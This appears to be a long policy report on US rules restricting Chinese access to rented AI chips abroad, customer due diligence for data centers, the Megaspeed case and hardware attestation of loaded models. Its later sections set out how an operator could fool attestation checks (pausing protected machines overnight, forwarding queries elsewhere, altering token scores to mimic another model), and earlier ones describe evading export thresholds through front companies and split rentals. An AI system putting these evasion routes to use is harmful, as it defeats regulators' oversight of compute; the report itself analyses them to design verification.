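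Whether a company breaks the rule depends on what it knows at the time of the transaction. A distributor that sold servers to the example site in good faith doesn't break the rule if the owner later signs up a Chinese tenant, but the owner might. In export law, an "in-country transfer" includes a change in who uses an item or what they use it for, even if nobody moves it. If the site starts supplying more than the threshold to Chinese companies, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a license. This applies even if that party had no role in the original sale, according to another law firm's analysis, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

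The rule can bind a Malaysian company because American export controls apply to a chip wherever it is. The foreign direct product rule extends those controls to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, and BIS kept that rule's worldwide scope. Foreign products with only a small share of American content are often exempt from US controls, but section 744.24 makes no such exception, so building H100s into a Malaysian server would not exempt them.

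The only exemption for a type of work lets Chinese companies rent unlimited compute for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS considers these less of a security threat. The exemption is hard to police because the same chips can do other work. If a Chinese video company rented 5,000 of the example site's H100s to recommend videos, the owner would need a way to know that the company wasn't using them at night to train a language model.

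Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This requirement is one of the rule's weaker points legally because BIS had told companies for years that its rules did not cover such rentals. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable".

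### Five countries and an exclusion for American companies

A separate part of the rule now requires exporters to get a license before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferring them within those countries, whoever the customers are. BIS considers the risk that chips will be diverted from these countries higher than normal, and the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries.

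Recipients with a US headquarters or parent are exempt, but the exporter must file reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

BIS can attach a condition about models to the license that the Malaysian owner of the example site needs. This exclusion lets an American cloud company build an identical data center next door without a license, so BIS cannot impose the condition that way. The American company still has to follow section 744.24 if it rents to Chinese customers. BIS could ask about models in the monthly reports, but its summary of the rule refers only to "certain reporting requirements".

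### What 12 million TPP amounts to

TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At the example site, 94 full servers stay under the threshold and the 95th crosses it.

Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. That gives it 36,000 TPP, so about 333 chips reach the threshold. Tencent's 15,000 B200s total 540 million TPP, 45 times the threshold.

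By comparison, the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 and never enforced, would have let exporters send up to 26.9 million TPP a year to a single recipient without a license, according to Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s, but the allowance covered chip shipments and excluded Chinese companies.

The new threshold slows the training of large models more than it limits their use. Suppose the example site rents 94 servers, or 752 chips, to Chinese companies. That is 7.5 percent of the site and about 6.6 million chip-hours a year. Training the model in the earlier calculation, with 100 billion active parameters and 10 trillion tokens, would take about 230 days on these chips, compared with 17 on the whole site. But if the tenants ran a finished model of that size, they could produce about 65 billion tokens a day. The military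 laboratory that sought H100s in May 2025 asked for sixteen, only 2 percent of the threshold.

An operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a customer's work between "linked data centers", because BIS adds up their compute. Data centers are linked if they share resources and balance their workloads over a network so that they work as one. A Malaysian company that rents 300 H100s to Chinese customers at each of three linked sites supplies 900 in total and needs a license.

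Dividing the work among unrelated companies looks easier. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten operators, and none of them would cross the threshold. Running a separate copy of a finished model at each one would not be difficult, but training a single model across all ten would be hard without fast connections, which might also make the sites "linked".

The rule's effect also depends on whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all Chinese customers together. Morrison Foerster describes it as a limit on access at a data center or across linked ones, which suggests a combined total. Wiley refers to compute provided to "an entity", which could mean a separate limit for each customer. If five Chinese tenants each rented 500 H100s, the example site would be far over a combined limit but under a per-customer one, so a cautious owner would count all the tenants'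 chips together.

### A rule about customers, not models

Section 744.24 appears to control who receives compute, not which model runs on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security mentions models in explaining the rule's purpose, which is to deny certain companies enough computing power for "training or running of advanced SI models". But the license requirement depends on where the customer has its headquarters and how much compute it gets, regardless of the model's origin.

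The new section does not apply if a Malaysian company with a Malaysian parent runs DeepSeek on all 10,000 chips to serve local hospitals, because no Chinese company receives any compute. The chips' owner does need a license to rent 1,000 of them to a Malaysian subsidiary of Alibaba, even if the subsidiary uses them to run Meta's Llama, an American model.

The words "to or for" and "indirect" make some cases less certain. The Malaysian company would probably be supplying compute "for" a Chinese company if it ran DeepSeek's own paid service under a contract with DeepSeek, or if it trained the next version of the model on DeepSeek's behalf. If it sold businesses in China access to the model, it might be supplying them with compute indirectly.

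Paying DeepSeek a license fee is different because the developer gets money but no computing power. BIS would have to read "for" very broadly to cover that, and more broadly still to cover a company that only downloaded the weights. So the rule can't serve as a ban on Chinese models, and a regulator that wants one has to use another legal instrument.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also removed the category for AI model weights from its regulations. That category came from the AI Diffusion Rule, published as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries. It also controlled exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models. Most companies would have had to comply from May 15, 2025, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, but BIS announced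 that month that it would not enforce the rule.

Even if the control on weights were in force, it would not keep Chinese models off American chips, because it covered the export of closed weights and the Chinese models at issue are open. Its removal simplifies the example site's declared business, since an American developer no longer faces that particular control when it puts a closed model on servers in Malaysia. But BIS now has no existing category for models that it could extend to prohibited ones.

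### Military intelligence and weapons

The May 2025 policy statement deals with what a model is for. It warns that companies may need a license when they know two things: that somebody will use advanced chips to train a model for a party with its headquarters in China or another D:5 country, and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. It covers three kinds of activity:

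- exporting chips to a data center provider
- transferring chips that a provider already has
- support by a "US person", such as an American engineer or company

The statement has no minimum amount of compute, so it can apply to a single server. However, it is guidance on existing rules and creates no new prohibition. It also describes only training, so it does not cover a customer that downloads a finished DeepSeek model and runs it.

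"Military intelligence" is also a narrow term. CSET explained in 2023 that it means the intelligence arms of foreign militaries, such as the Intelligence Bureau of the PLA's Joint Staff Department. A PLA unit that wants a command system for unmanned vehicles might not qualify.

Existing controls on US persons go further in one way. According to CSET's analysis, they barred Americans from knowingly supporting a military-intelligence user with any cloud service, which would include running a finished model. But a foreign subsidiary of an American company is not a US person, although its American employees are, so these controls would not reach the example site's rentals if it employed no Americans. In December 2022, Congress gave BIS the power to restrict Americans' support for foreign military, security and intelligence services more generally, but BIS had not written that into its regulations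 when CSET did its analysis.

The PLA supplier from the previous section, which rents two servers through a front company, could therefore be outside both rules. Its sixteen H100s are far below the threshold in section 744.24. If the supplier only runs a finished model for a unit outside military intelligence, the policy statement doesn't clearly apply either. A license condition or loan covenant could close this gap by forbidding work for China's military in any amount. BIS can also put a foreign company on the Entity List for training models that could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, even if the company has broken no rule.

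### The dispute over the remote access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argues that controls on shipping chips make little sense if the companies they target can use the same chips over the internet. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to align controls on shipments and remote access. According to Tan, supporters of cloud controls also argued on commercial grounds that Chinese developers were using American chips to catch up with American models and could then take customers from them. They also expected controls to give Washington more bargaining power with Beijing, because Chinese companies would have fewer ways to get the best chips.

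There is good evidence that Chinese companies rented chips abroad on a large scale, but some analysts have doubted how much any single customer gained. For example, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, which Tan describes as enough to fine-tune a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one.

That seems too dismissive. If those chips were B200s and ran at 40 percent of their top speed, they could train the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation in about 34 days. The model would not match the best American models of 2026, but training it would go far beyond fine-tuning.

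Industry's first objection is cost. Two and a half weeks after the rule took effect, cloud companies had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarizes figures from the chip research firm of that name. Some of the delayed business may return once companies have licenses. But many of the region's contracts with Chinese customers run for five to seven years, and a data center that relied on one to borrow money could be in trouble by February.

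Companies also object to the drafting. Morrison Foerster suggests that they use the public comment period, which ends on January 19, to question the threshold and how linked data centers are added up. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS issued the 132-page rule without asking for comments first. The bureau has also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, which a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan was unprecedented in their experience. Questions such as the meaning of "for" may be harder to settle because BIS has to answer them but did not draft the text.

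A broader objection is that customers in Southeast Asia will turn to Chinese chips. This may become a serious problem, but Chinese suppliers had a severe shortage of AI chips for export when Tan wrote in May. China could also retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it restricted rare earth exports after Washington extended its controls to subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Some people in Washington may also miss the old arrangement, because US intelligence agencies may be able to learn something about Chinese developers' work when those developers rent from American cloud companies.

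The more immediate problem for model verification is that the rule encourages operators to avoid Chinese customers but gives them no reason to check which models run on their sites. An owner could turn away every Chinese company, comply fully and still run Chinese models throughout the site.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would take a more direct approach by redefining exports to include remote access to computing power, so BIS could regulate the cloud service itself. The House passed an earlier version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate does not appear to have passed it.

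The bill would still add to the November rule because it would cover data centers in the United States as well as abroad. Selling chips to an American company inside the United States isn't an export, so section 744.24 can't stop a Chinese developer from renting them there. The bill would also give BIS a stronger legal basis if a company disputed that signing a new tenant amounts to transferring a chip.

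The bill would still have cloud providers check customers, by verifying that each one is either unrestricted or licensed. BIS might be able to write rules about particular uses under the new power, but the bill itself would not prohibit any model.

### A license condition for the example site

The site's Malaysian owner needs a license for the chips, so a license condition is the most practical place for a rule about models. BIS could require the owner to sign an undertaking to serve only the declared American model, to put the same term in any rental contract, and to keep records that inspectors can check. If the owner also had an EXIM loan, a matching covenant would give EXIM the right to act too.

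The condition should last as long as the chips are in use. The owner could not easily escape it by selling the servers to another Malaysian company, because a transfer within Malaysia now needs its own license, and BIS could repeat the condition in that license. But a sale to a company headquartered in the United States would fall under the exclusion and need no new license. The condition would then carry over only if BIS had made the first owner promise to pass it on to any buyer.

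## Finding out who is using the compute

If the owner of the example site promises to do no work for China's military, it must know who its customers are to keep that promise. The remote access rule also depends on who receives the compute. Both require a know-your-customer check, like the one a bank makes before it opens an account.

For detecting military use, finding out who is using the compute matters more than any test of the model. If a Malaysian hospital and a supplier to the PLA each rent a server and load the same DeepSeek weights, even a perfect test of the weights would give the same result for both, although the hospital's use may be harmless and the supplier's is forbidden. The useful evidence is in company registers, contracts and invoices.

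### Steps and warning signs

Even before November, US authorities expected data centers to investigate their customers in return for access to controlled chips, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide from February. In the remote access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires "robust due diligence" that covers direct and indirect ownership. In practice the work comes down to six steps:

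1. Identify the company that signs the contract.
2. Trace its ownership up to the ultimate parent.
3. If the customer resells the capacity, find out who uses it.
4. Record what each user will do with it.
5. Watch for changes in any of these.
6. Stop work where the law requires it, and report.

At every step the provider looks for warning signs, which the Bureau of Industry and Security calls red flags. In its May 2025 policy statement, the Bureau pointed companies to two sets. The older, general list includes a buyer who is reluctant to say what a product is for, or whose order doesn't fit its line of business. Guidance on AI chips, issued the same day as the policy statement, adds more specific signs. One is a buyer that entered the market after October 2022, when the main US chip controls on China began. Another is a data center that can't confirm it has the power and cooling to run the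 chips it is ordering.

A company that sees a red flag has to ask more questions, even though the customer may be telling the truth, because BIS can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

### A Singapore reseller at the example site

Suppose a Singapore company wants to rent 1,000 of the example site's H100s for a year and rent them out to its own customers. Those chips fill 125 servers, a tenth of the site, and total about 15.8 million TPP. If Chinese companies used all of them, the site would exceed the rule's threshold of 12 million TPP and the owner would need a license.

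The owner first checks the reseller's registration, directors, address and bank details, and compares the names with the Entity List and similar lists. Someone should also visit the office. The owner should ask more questions if the company is three months old, employs nobody who could manage 125 servers and pays from an unrelated account in Hong Kong. These checks take a few days at most. They show that a real company has signed the contract, but not who controls the company.

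Tracing the ownership is slower. If the reseller belongs to a Hong Kong group, it counts as Chinese under US export controls, and the owner would need a license even if every end user were Malaysian. A smaller Chinese stake doesn't trigger that requirement, but it can still matter if the shareholder is on the Entity List. In September 2025, BIS extended the list's restrictions to foreign companies that listed companies own 50 percent or more, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025). Kharon, a company that sells data on corporate ownership, points out that stakes are added together, so two listed companies with 30 and 25 percent of the reseller would bring it under the restrictions. BIS also treats a significant minority stake as a red flag.

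(BIS suspended that 50 percent rule for a year after trade talks with China. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, so a cautious owner should assume that the rule applies again unless BIS has extended the pause.)

The owner also needs to know who the reseller's customers are, because indirect access counts. It needs a list that gives each customer's parent company and number of servers, and the servers have to add up to 125. The owner needs a license if Chinese companies use more than 94 servers at the site, counting both the reseller's customers and any that rent from the owner directly.

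A reseller has a good commercial reason to refuse to share its customer list. The list may be its most valuable asset, and the owner could use it to approach the tenants directly. One solution is for an outside auditor to hold the list and give the owner only the totals by country of headquarters. The contract should also forbid tenants to sublet without permission, or the owner will face the same problem with subtenants.

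Each tenant then states in writing whether it will train or run models, which models, and on whose behalf. It also declares that it won't work for any country's military-intelligence service or for China's military. Such a statement takes almost no effort to collect or to fake. It is still worth having because a false one gives the owner grounds to end the contract and can help prosecutors show intent. Inspectors can also compare the declared workload with what the chips appear to be doing.

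The answers can go out of date quickly. Suppose Chinese tenants have 90 of the servers in January and one of them takes another five in March. The fifth server puts the site over the threshold, so the owner needs a license before handing over that server. A quarterly report would arrive too late. The contract should require notice before a new tenant starts or an existing one expands, and when the reseller's shares change hands, a change nobody at the site would otherwise notice.

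A company may not proceed with a transaction once it knows that a violation has occurred or is about to. The owner has to stop first, and can then apply for a license or report the matter to BIS. A condition in the site's own chip license could also require the owner to send BIS a regular list of all its customers, with each customer's parent company, the chips it uses and its stated purpose. Without that list, BIS would hear mainly about customers the owner was already worried about.

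### Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

Chinese companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and INF Tech rented Nvidia chips in the region, and a customer check would have identified them early. A provider would have found Alibaba at the first step if it signed with the company itself, or at the second if it signed with a subsidiary in Singapore. But renting to these companies was generally legal before November 19, so providers would not usually have had to refuse them. The leases are therefore evidence of a gap in the law more than of failed checks.

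Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to sell the chips to a company whose ultimate parent is based in China, wherever the buyer is. BIS confirmed this in guidance on May 31, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese developer could rent H100s freely, but a seller who had traced its ownership would have known that it needed a license to sell them to the subsidiary. The same guidance let data centers that had received chips without the proper license keep using them until further notice.

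These cases may make future checks look easier than they will be, because Chinese companies had little reason to hide while renting was legal. Under the new rule, a large Chinese customer that can't get a license has a reason to rent through someone else. Shortly before the rule came out, Reuters reported from unnamed sources that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia capacity abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026).

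### The Megaspeed affair

US authorities suspect that some of the Nvidia chips Megaspeed bought for its cloud business went to restricted destinations, but nobody has proved this publicly. Greenwood and Cameron, in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*, give the following dates, mostly from a statement by the US Commerce and Justice Departments:

- **2024:** The departments notice "suspicious activity" and begin to investigate.
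- **February 2025:** Singapore opens a separate investigation into possible false declarations connected to server purchases.
- **May 2025:** US investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.
- **Later:** US officials inspect Megaspeed and interview Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time. The Justice Department then takes the lead in a criminal investigation.

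Megaspeed says Alice Huang left on August 30, 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, the company hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation in November 2026 and said the reports about it were "not supported by verifiable evidence".

Reported figures for Megaspeed's purchases vary widely. Johnson cites reports that Alice Huang helped broker $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and that some of those chips may have gone to China. A headline shown with The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* refers to more than $7 billion in chip sales to China. *Nvidia Probes Jensen Huang Over China Espionage Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, acquired $4.8 billion of Nvidia equipment between June 2024 and February 2026. These figures may measure different things, and none of them shows how many chips left Malaysia.

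Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang. *What Is Megaspeed?* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that US intelligence officials believe she had been recruited to gather information for China's Ministry of State Security. That allegation is also unproven. Nvidia says it has no reason to believe that its secrets or US national security were compromised, and its board has announced an independent investigation. Singapore has said that its own inquiry into Alice Huang isn't about espionage.

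Several steps of a customer check might have raised concerns about Megaspeed. A visit to the company might have been enough, since CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* describes empty premises and an unusual global footprint. If Megaspeed had a Chinese parent, tracing its ownership would have shown that each sale needed a license. CBS News reports unresolved questions about whether the company is a front for the Chinese government.

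If Megaspeed really was a Singaporean company, as it was registered, only a check after delivery would have worked. Mills reports that inspectors found Nvidia equipment still sealed at Megaspeed's Malaysian data center, which suggested that the chips were on their way somewhere else. (Mills writes that this discovery started the US investigation, but by the departments' account the inspection came after the investigation began.) The equipment may have been sealed for an innocent reason, such as a construction delay. The data center's electricity bill would help to show whether the chips were in use there. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including a share of the server, $4.8 billion would buy 120,000 chips, twelve times as many as the example site has. If they were H100s, they would draw around 156 megawatts at full load, not counting cooling. A bill for much less power would show that many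 of the chips were idle or elsewhere.

The dates also suggest that blocking a customer by name can miss its affiliates. If Mills is right about Speedmatrix, the affiliate kept acquiring Nvidia equipment for eight months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. It may have bought from other suppliers or received orders placed earlier. Either way, a block on one company also has to cover its affiliates and the distributors who might supply them.

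### Customers who would pass

The PLA supplier from the earlier sections wants only two servers. Its front company could have a Malaysian director, a real office and a plausible business, such as transcribing medical records. If it answered every question consistently, it would probably pass a customer check. These checks are the main way to find small military customers, but they work much better against large, well-known companies that need thousands of chips.

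Registers don't always show the real owner either. When BIS explained the 50 percent rule, it acknowledged "opaque ownership structures and limited access to accurate ownership data" in some jurisdictions, as quoted by Kharon. A Chinese owner can stay out of the documents by having a nominee shareholder hold the shares on its behalf. Each reseller in the chain adds another set of documents that the site's owner has to take on trust.

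Even an accurate ownership record may not reveal that a civilian company passes its results to the military. The Chinese company Haucore is an example, though it dealt in components, not computing. Kharon found from procurement records that, before the US government restricted it, Haucore bought advanced parts from Western companies and sold finished products to China's defense sector. In one 2021 bid, it supplied a laser diode to an institute of the academy that develops and tests China's nuclear weapons. A company could do the same with a fine-tuned model or a batch of translated documents, which would be even harder to trace than a laser part. Searching Chinese procurement records for the customer's name is a useful extra check, although the public records are incomplete.

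Privacy law in the host country can also restrict what the owner discloses about tenants. Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Act sets conditions on sending personal data abroad. The name of a corporate tenant is not usually personal data, but a director's passport or a log of individual users may be. The owner can ask for consent in the contract and send BIS only company names, chip counts and countries of headquarters. Giving American inspectors open access to customer files would be harder, and a Malaysian ministry that rents servers at the site might refuse such access for reasons other than privacy.

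### Who pays for the check

Cloud providers can reasonably object to being asked to investigate their customers. A provider of bare servers sees little of what its customers do, whereas a bank at least sees its customers' payments. Lawyers already advise companies along the supply chain to do much of this work. In June, for example, Holland & Knight (2026) told exporters and resellers to check the corporate structure and headquarters of both customers and end users. The same reseller may therefore have to answer similar questions from the chip seller, the server maker and the data center.

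A thorough check on a customer costs little relative to a large contract. Suppose the check costs $25,000 and a chip rents for $2 an hour. The Singapore reseller's 1,000 chips would bring in about $17.5 million a year, so the check would cost 0.14 percent of the revenue. The front company's two servers would bring in about $280,000 a year, so the check would cost 9 percent. An owner with hundreds of small customers can't afford to check every one that thoroughly. It would probably check most of them quickly and save the full procedure for resellers and customers with red flags, which a careful front company would avoid raising.

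Losing the customer costs far more than asking the questions. If the reseller leaves, the owner loses the whole $17.5 million, and the money may go to a competitor that asks fewer questions. This gives a provider a strong reason to accept inadequate answers. Nvidia had a similar conflict of interest with Megaspeed, on a much larger scale.

BIS can change these incentives by penalizing providers who don't ask who is using their compute. The remote access rule also puts pressure on the providers' governments, because Commerce says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or stricter chip licensing. Malaysia therefore has a reason to require the same checks of every data center, so that careful owners don't lose business to careless ones. An independent auditor would also help, but only if the regulator chooses the auditor and the owner can't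 replace one for finding problems.

### The 2024 proposal for American cloud companies

The US government has tried to make customer checks compulsory before. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed that January, would have required American providers of rented computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers. It was meant to carry out a January 2021 executive order on malicious hacking, a concern because attackers can rent American servers under false names. The proposal also covered foreign resellers of American cloud services and would have required providers to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could be used for such attacks.

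Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the separate 2023 order that had called for the reports on model training, but he had issued the 2021 order on customer identity himself.

The proposal would have helped with the first few steps of the check by giving American providers and their resellers a common standard for identifying customers. Identity checks alone would not have shown what a customer did with the chips or whether it passed the results to the PLA. The proposal also would not have applied to the example site, because its Malaysian owner rents out its own servers and doesn't resell an American company's service.

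## Having the hardware report which model is loaded

A customer check doesn't establish which model a tenant runs, because a dishonest tenant will name an approved one. Many recent processors and AI chips can provide better evidence through attestation. The hardware signs a report of the software it has loaded, and that software adds the model's identity. An inspector in Washington can check the report without seeing the customer's data or the model's weights.

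Attestation is part of confidential computing, a way to protect data on a machine that belongs to somebody else. The hardware sets aside a protected execution environment and encrypts its memory. The machine's owner can switch the environment off but can't read or alter what is inside. Companies mostly use this to keep their data private from cloud providers, but a regulator would use it to check on the company that runs the servers.

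### How the check works

The check relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash (64 characters for the common function SHA-256). The same file always gives the same hash. Changing a single number in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file.

Suppose an inspector wants to know which model one of the example site's servers has loaded. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describes the general procedure, and *EnclaveX* (2026) covers the part that involves Nvidia's chips. Together they give six steps:

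1. The server's main processor starts a protected virtual machine.
2. Before the virtual machine runs, the processor hashes its starting contents. This hash, called a measurement, identifies the software inside, including the program that will load the model.
3. That software sends a random number to each AI chip. The chip returns a report that contains the number and a signature made with the chip's own private key. The software checks the signature against Nvidia's certificates and confirms that Nvidia has not revoked them.
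4. The loading program hashes the weight files.
5. The inspector sends a new random number. The processor signs a report that covers this number, the measurement and the weight hash. The number stops the operator from sending an old report.
6. The inspector's computer checks the signature against the processor maker's certificates, then compares the measurement and the weight hash with lists of approved ones.

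The hardware measures only the software, and the software hashes the weights, so a loading program could be written to hash an approved file and load a different one. The measurement in step 2 protects against this. If the loading program is open source, the inspector can read it, build a copy and confirm that the copy gives the same measurement.

These checks take little computing time. At an assumed 2 gigabytes per second, a server could hash 200 gigabytes of weights in under two minutes, and it needs to do so only once. The design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), for example, hashes the weights at startup and uses the result in every later report. If the example site's 1,250 servers each reported every ten minutes, the inspector's computer would receive 180,000 reports a day, or about two per second.

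### A design that rejects the wrong weights

In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) describe CORDE, a working system from November that goes further by refusing to load weights with the wrong hash. They built it for privacy, not regulation. They and Imamura work at Acompany, a Japanese confidential computing company.

In CORDE, the expected model version and the hashes of its files are part of the packaged software that the hardware measures. The weights are downloaded separately. At startup, a loader hashes the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) and compares the results with the expected hashes. vLLM, the program that runs the model, can load the files only if the hashes match. It also can't start until another check has confirmed that the AI chip is genuine and in its protected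 mode.

An operator who wanted to run a different model would have to change the expected hashes. That would change the measurement, and the inspector would see a software version that isn't on the list. But the operator chose to install the software that blocks other models, so this safeguard is weaker than a chip that blocks unapproved work whatever software it runs.

Shiina and colleagues tested CORDE on Microsoft's cloud with a single H100. Their main test measured the slowdown from CORDE's privacy log, which records any user data before it leaves the protected environment. Over 723 tasks in which an AI agent used simulated shopping, music and other apps, the log added 0.44 percent to the average task time. All 13,402 of the agent's outgoing requests matched an entry in the log. When the researchers made the log fail, the outgoing requests stopped, as intended.

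They did not report a separate test of the weight check, such as altering one file to see whether the loader rejected it. The weight check probably works, because comparing hashes is routine. The 0.44 percent also excludes the overhead of the protected environment, because the system they compared CORDE with ran in one too. It is less certain whether the results hold for larger models. The test model had 32 billion parameters and fit on one chip, but the example site's model needs at least 200 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so it needs at least three of the site's H100s.

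The test model was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The hardware signs a report for a Chinese model as it does for an American one, so whether a model passes depends entirely on which hashes the regulator has approved.

### What a valid report proves

A valid report proves that a particular machine loaded particular files at a particular time. This is strong evidence that the example site serves an American model, especially if all 1,250 servers return valid reports.

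Hardware reports are much stronger evidence of which model a server has loaded than of whether the whole site is free of prohibited models. Valid reports from 1,249 of a site's 1,250 servers don't show what the last one is running. The inspector needs a list of the site's chips to notice that one is missing, and has to look separately for machines that nobody declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) treats proving that no undeclared work took place as a separate verification goal.

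A report also doesn't show what the machine did earlier. The operator could shut down the protected virtual machine at eight in the evening, run DeepSeek overnight without protection, and restart the approved model at eight in the morning. A report at noon would be valid every day, even though half of the server's time was unaccounted for. Asking for reports every few minutes, at unpredictable times, would make this much harder. But servers miss reports for innocent reasons too, such as crashes and maintenance, so some chip-hours would still go unexplained.

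A server could also load the approved model without using it, and pass users' questions to another machine that runs a prohibited one. As Shiina and colleagues point out, a protected virtual machine does not by itself restrict network traffic, so the inspector has to confirm that the approved software cannot forward questions this way. A stronger version of attestation would sign every answer. The *Trusted Model Environment* design does this by linking the model, the input and the output in one signed statement. If answers are not signed, an inspector could still check a sample by re-running the questions on the approved model.

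Even when the approved model produces the answers, the operator can change them without touching the weights. In *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026), the methods include hidden instructions and adjustments to the score that the model gives each possible next token. Camargo proves that such adjustments can produce almost any result. If the model gives a token the probability P and the operator wants Q, it adds

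log(Q ÷ P)

to that token's score. This works for any set of probabilities, as long as the original model gives at least some chance to every token the operator wants to use.

In theory, then, an operator could load an approved American model and make its answers match a Chinese model's exactly. This would be expensive, because the operator would have to run the Chinese model somewhere to calculate Q. An operator is much more likely to use hidden instructions, which are cheap, to make an approved model avoid certain topics. The list therefore needs to cover the software and standing instructions as well as the weights. Microsoft already publishes a policy that names the approved versions of all three for its confidential AI service, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

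All of this depends on the hardware's keys being secure, which published attacks make less certain when the operator controls the building.

### Keeping the list of approved hashes

Attestation software can work from a list of allowed hashes or a list of banned ones. Imamura gives the example of banning software versions with known security flaws. For models, a list of banned hashes would be almost useless, because anyone could change one of DeepSeek's weights slightly and give the file a new hash without noticeably affecting the model's answers. The regulator therefore has to list the hashes of the models it approves and treat everything else as unapproved.

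Every version of an approved model then needs its own entry. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and compressing a model, usually by storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory, changes nearly all of them. Saving the same weights in another file format also gives a new hash. When some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and add a small file called an adapter, the check has to cover both files.

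The example site serves one model, so its list would be short. A large cloud service would need a much longer one. If it offered 20 models, updated each one monthly and kept three compressed versions of each, it would need 720 entries a year. If 300 of its customers also fine-tuned a model every month, that would add 3,600 entries a year. The hashes would not show which models were harmless, so a bank's fine-tuned version of an approved model and a renamed copy of DeepSeek would both appear as unknown files.

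No official list of approved model hashes appears to exist, but developers and Commerce could create one together. Each developer knows which files belong to each of its releases, so it could hash them and sign the result. Commerce already applies the ownership rule, so it could sign a statement that a developer's model is approved. But Commerce's first designations took months, and a developer can't wait that long to release a security fix. To avoid that delay, Commerce could approve routine updates in advance, check some of them later and withdraw any entry that turned out to be wrong.

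Some of the work could be automated. Imamura describes a technique called attestable build, in which a protected machine turns source code into a finished program and signs a report that links the hashes of the two. Similarly, a protected machine could compress an approved model with a known program and sign a report that links the old hash to the new one. For fine-tuning, the report could prove which model the developer started from. The regulator would still have to decide how much fine-tuning an approved model can have before it needs a new approval.

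### Closed models

Developers of closed models can take part because the inspector needs only the hash, which doesn't reveal the weights. An American developer could encrypt its weights before sending them to Malaysia and release the key only to a machine that passes attestation, so the site's owner would never have a readable copy. Since the weights are among the developer's most valuable assets, this protection gives it its own reason to use the system.

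But the hash of a secret file proves very little by itself. In Imamura's words, a verifier can confirm only that "something with this digest is running". A dishonest company could give a Chinese model an American name and register its hash, and the verifier would have no way to examine the file.

Imamura proposes an attestable audit, in which a separate protected machine loads the secret weights, runs a published test and signs a report that links the score to the hash. When the same hash later appears in a report from the example site, the inspector knows that the model there is the one that got that score. So far, Imamura has demonstrated the idea only on a short program with a security scanner, not on a language model. A developer could also run many tests and present only the good results, so the regulator would need to choose the tests itself. The score also doesn't prove who developed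 the model.

Foreign buyers could use the same method. In its response to Commerce's request for information, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, suggested that export packages include tools for testing closed American models on the buyer's premises without access to the weights. It cited Google's Distributed Cloud as an existing product that hosts models locally and limits what users can see of them.

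### What companies offer in 2026

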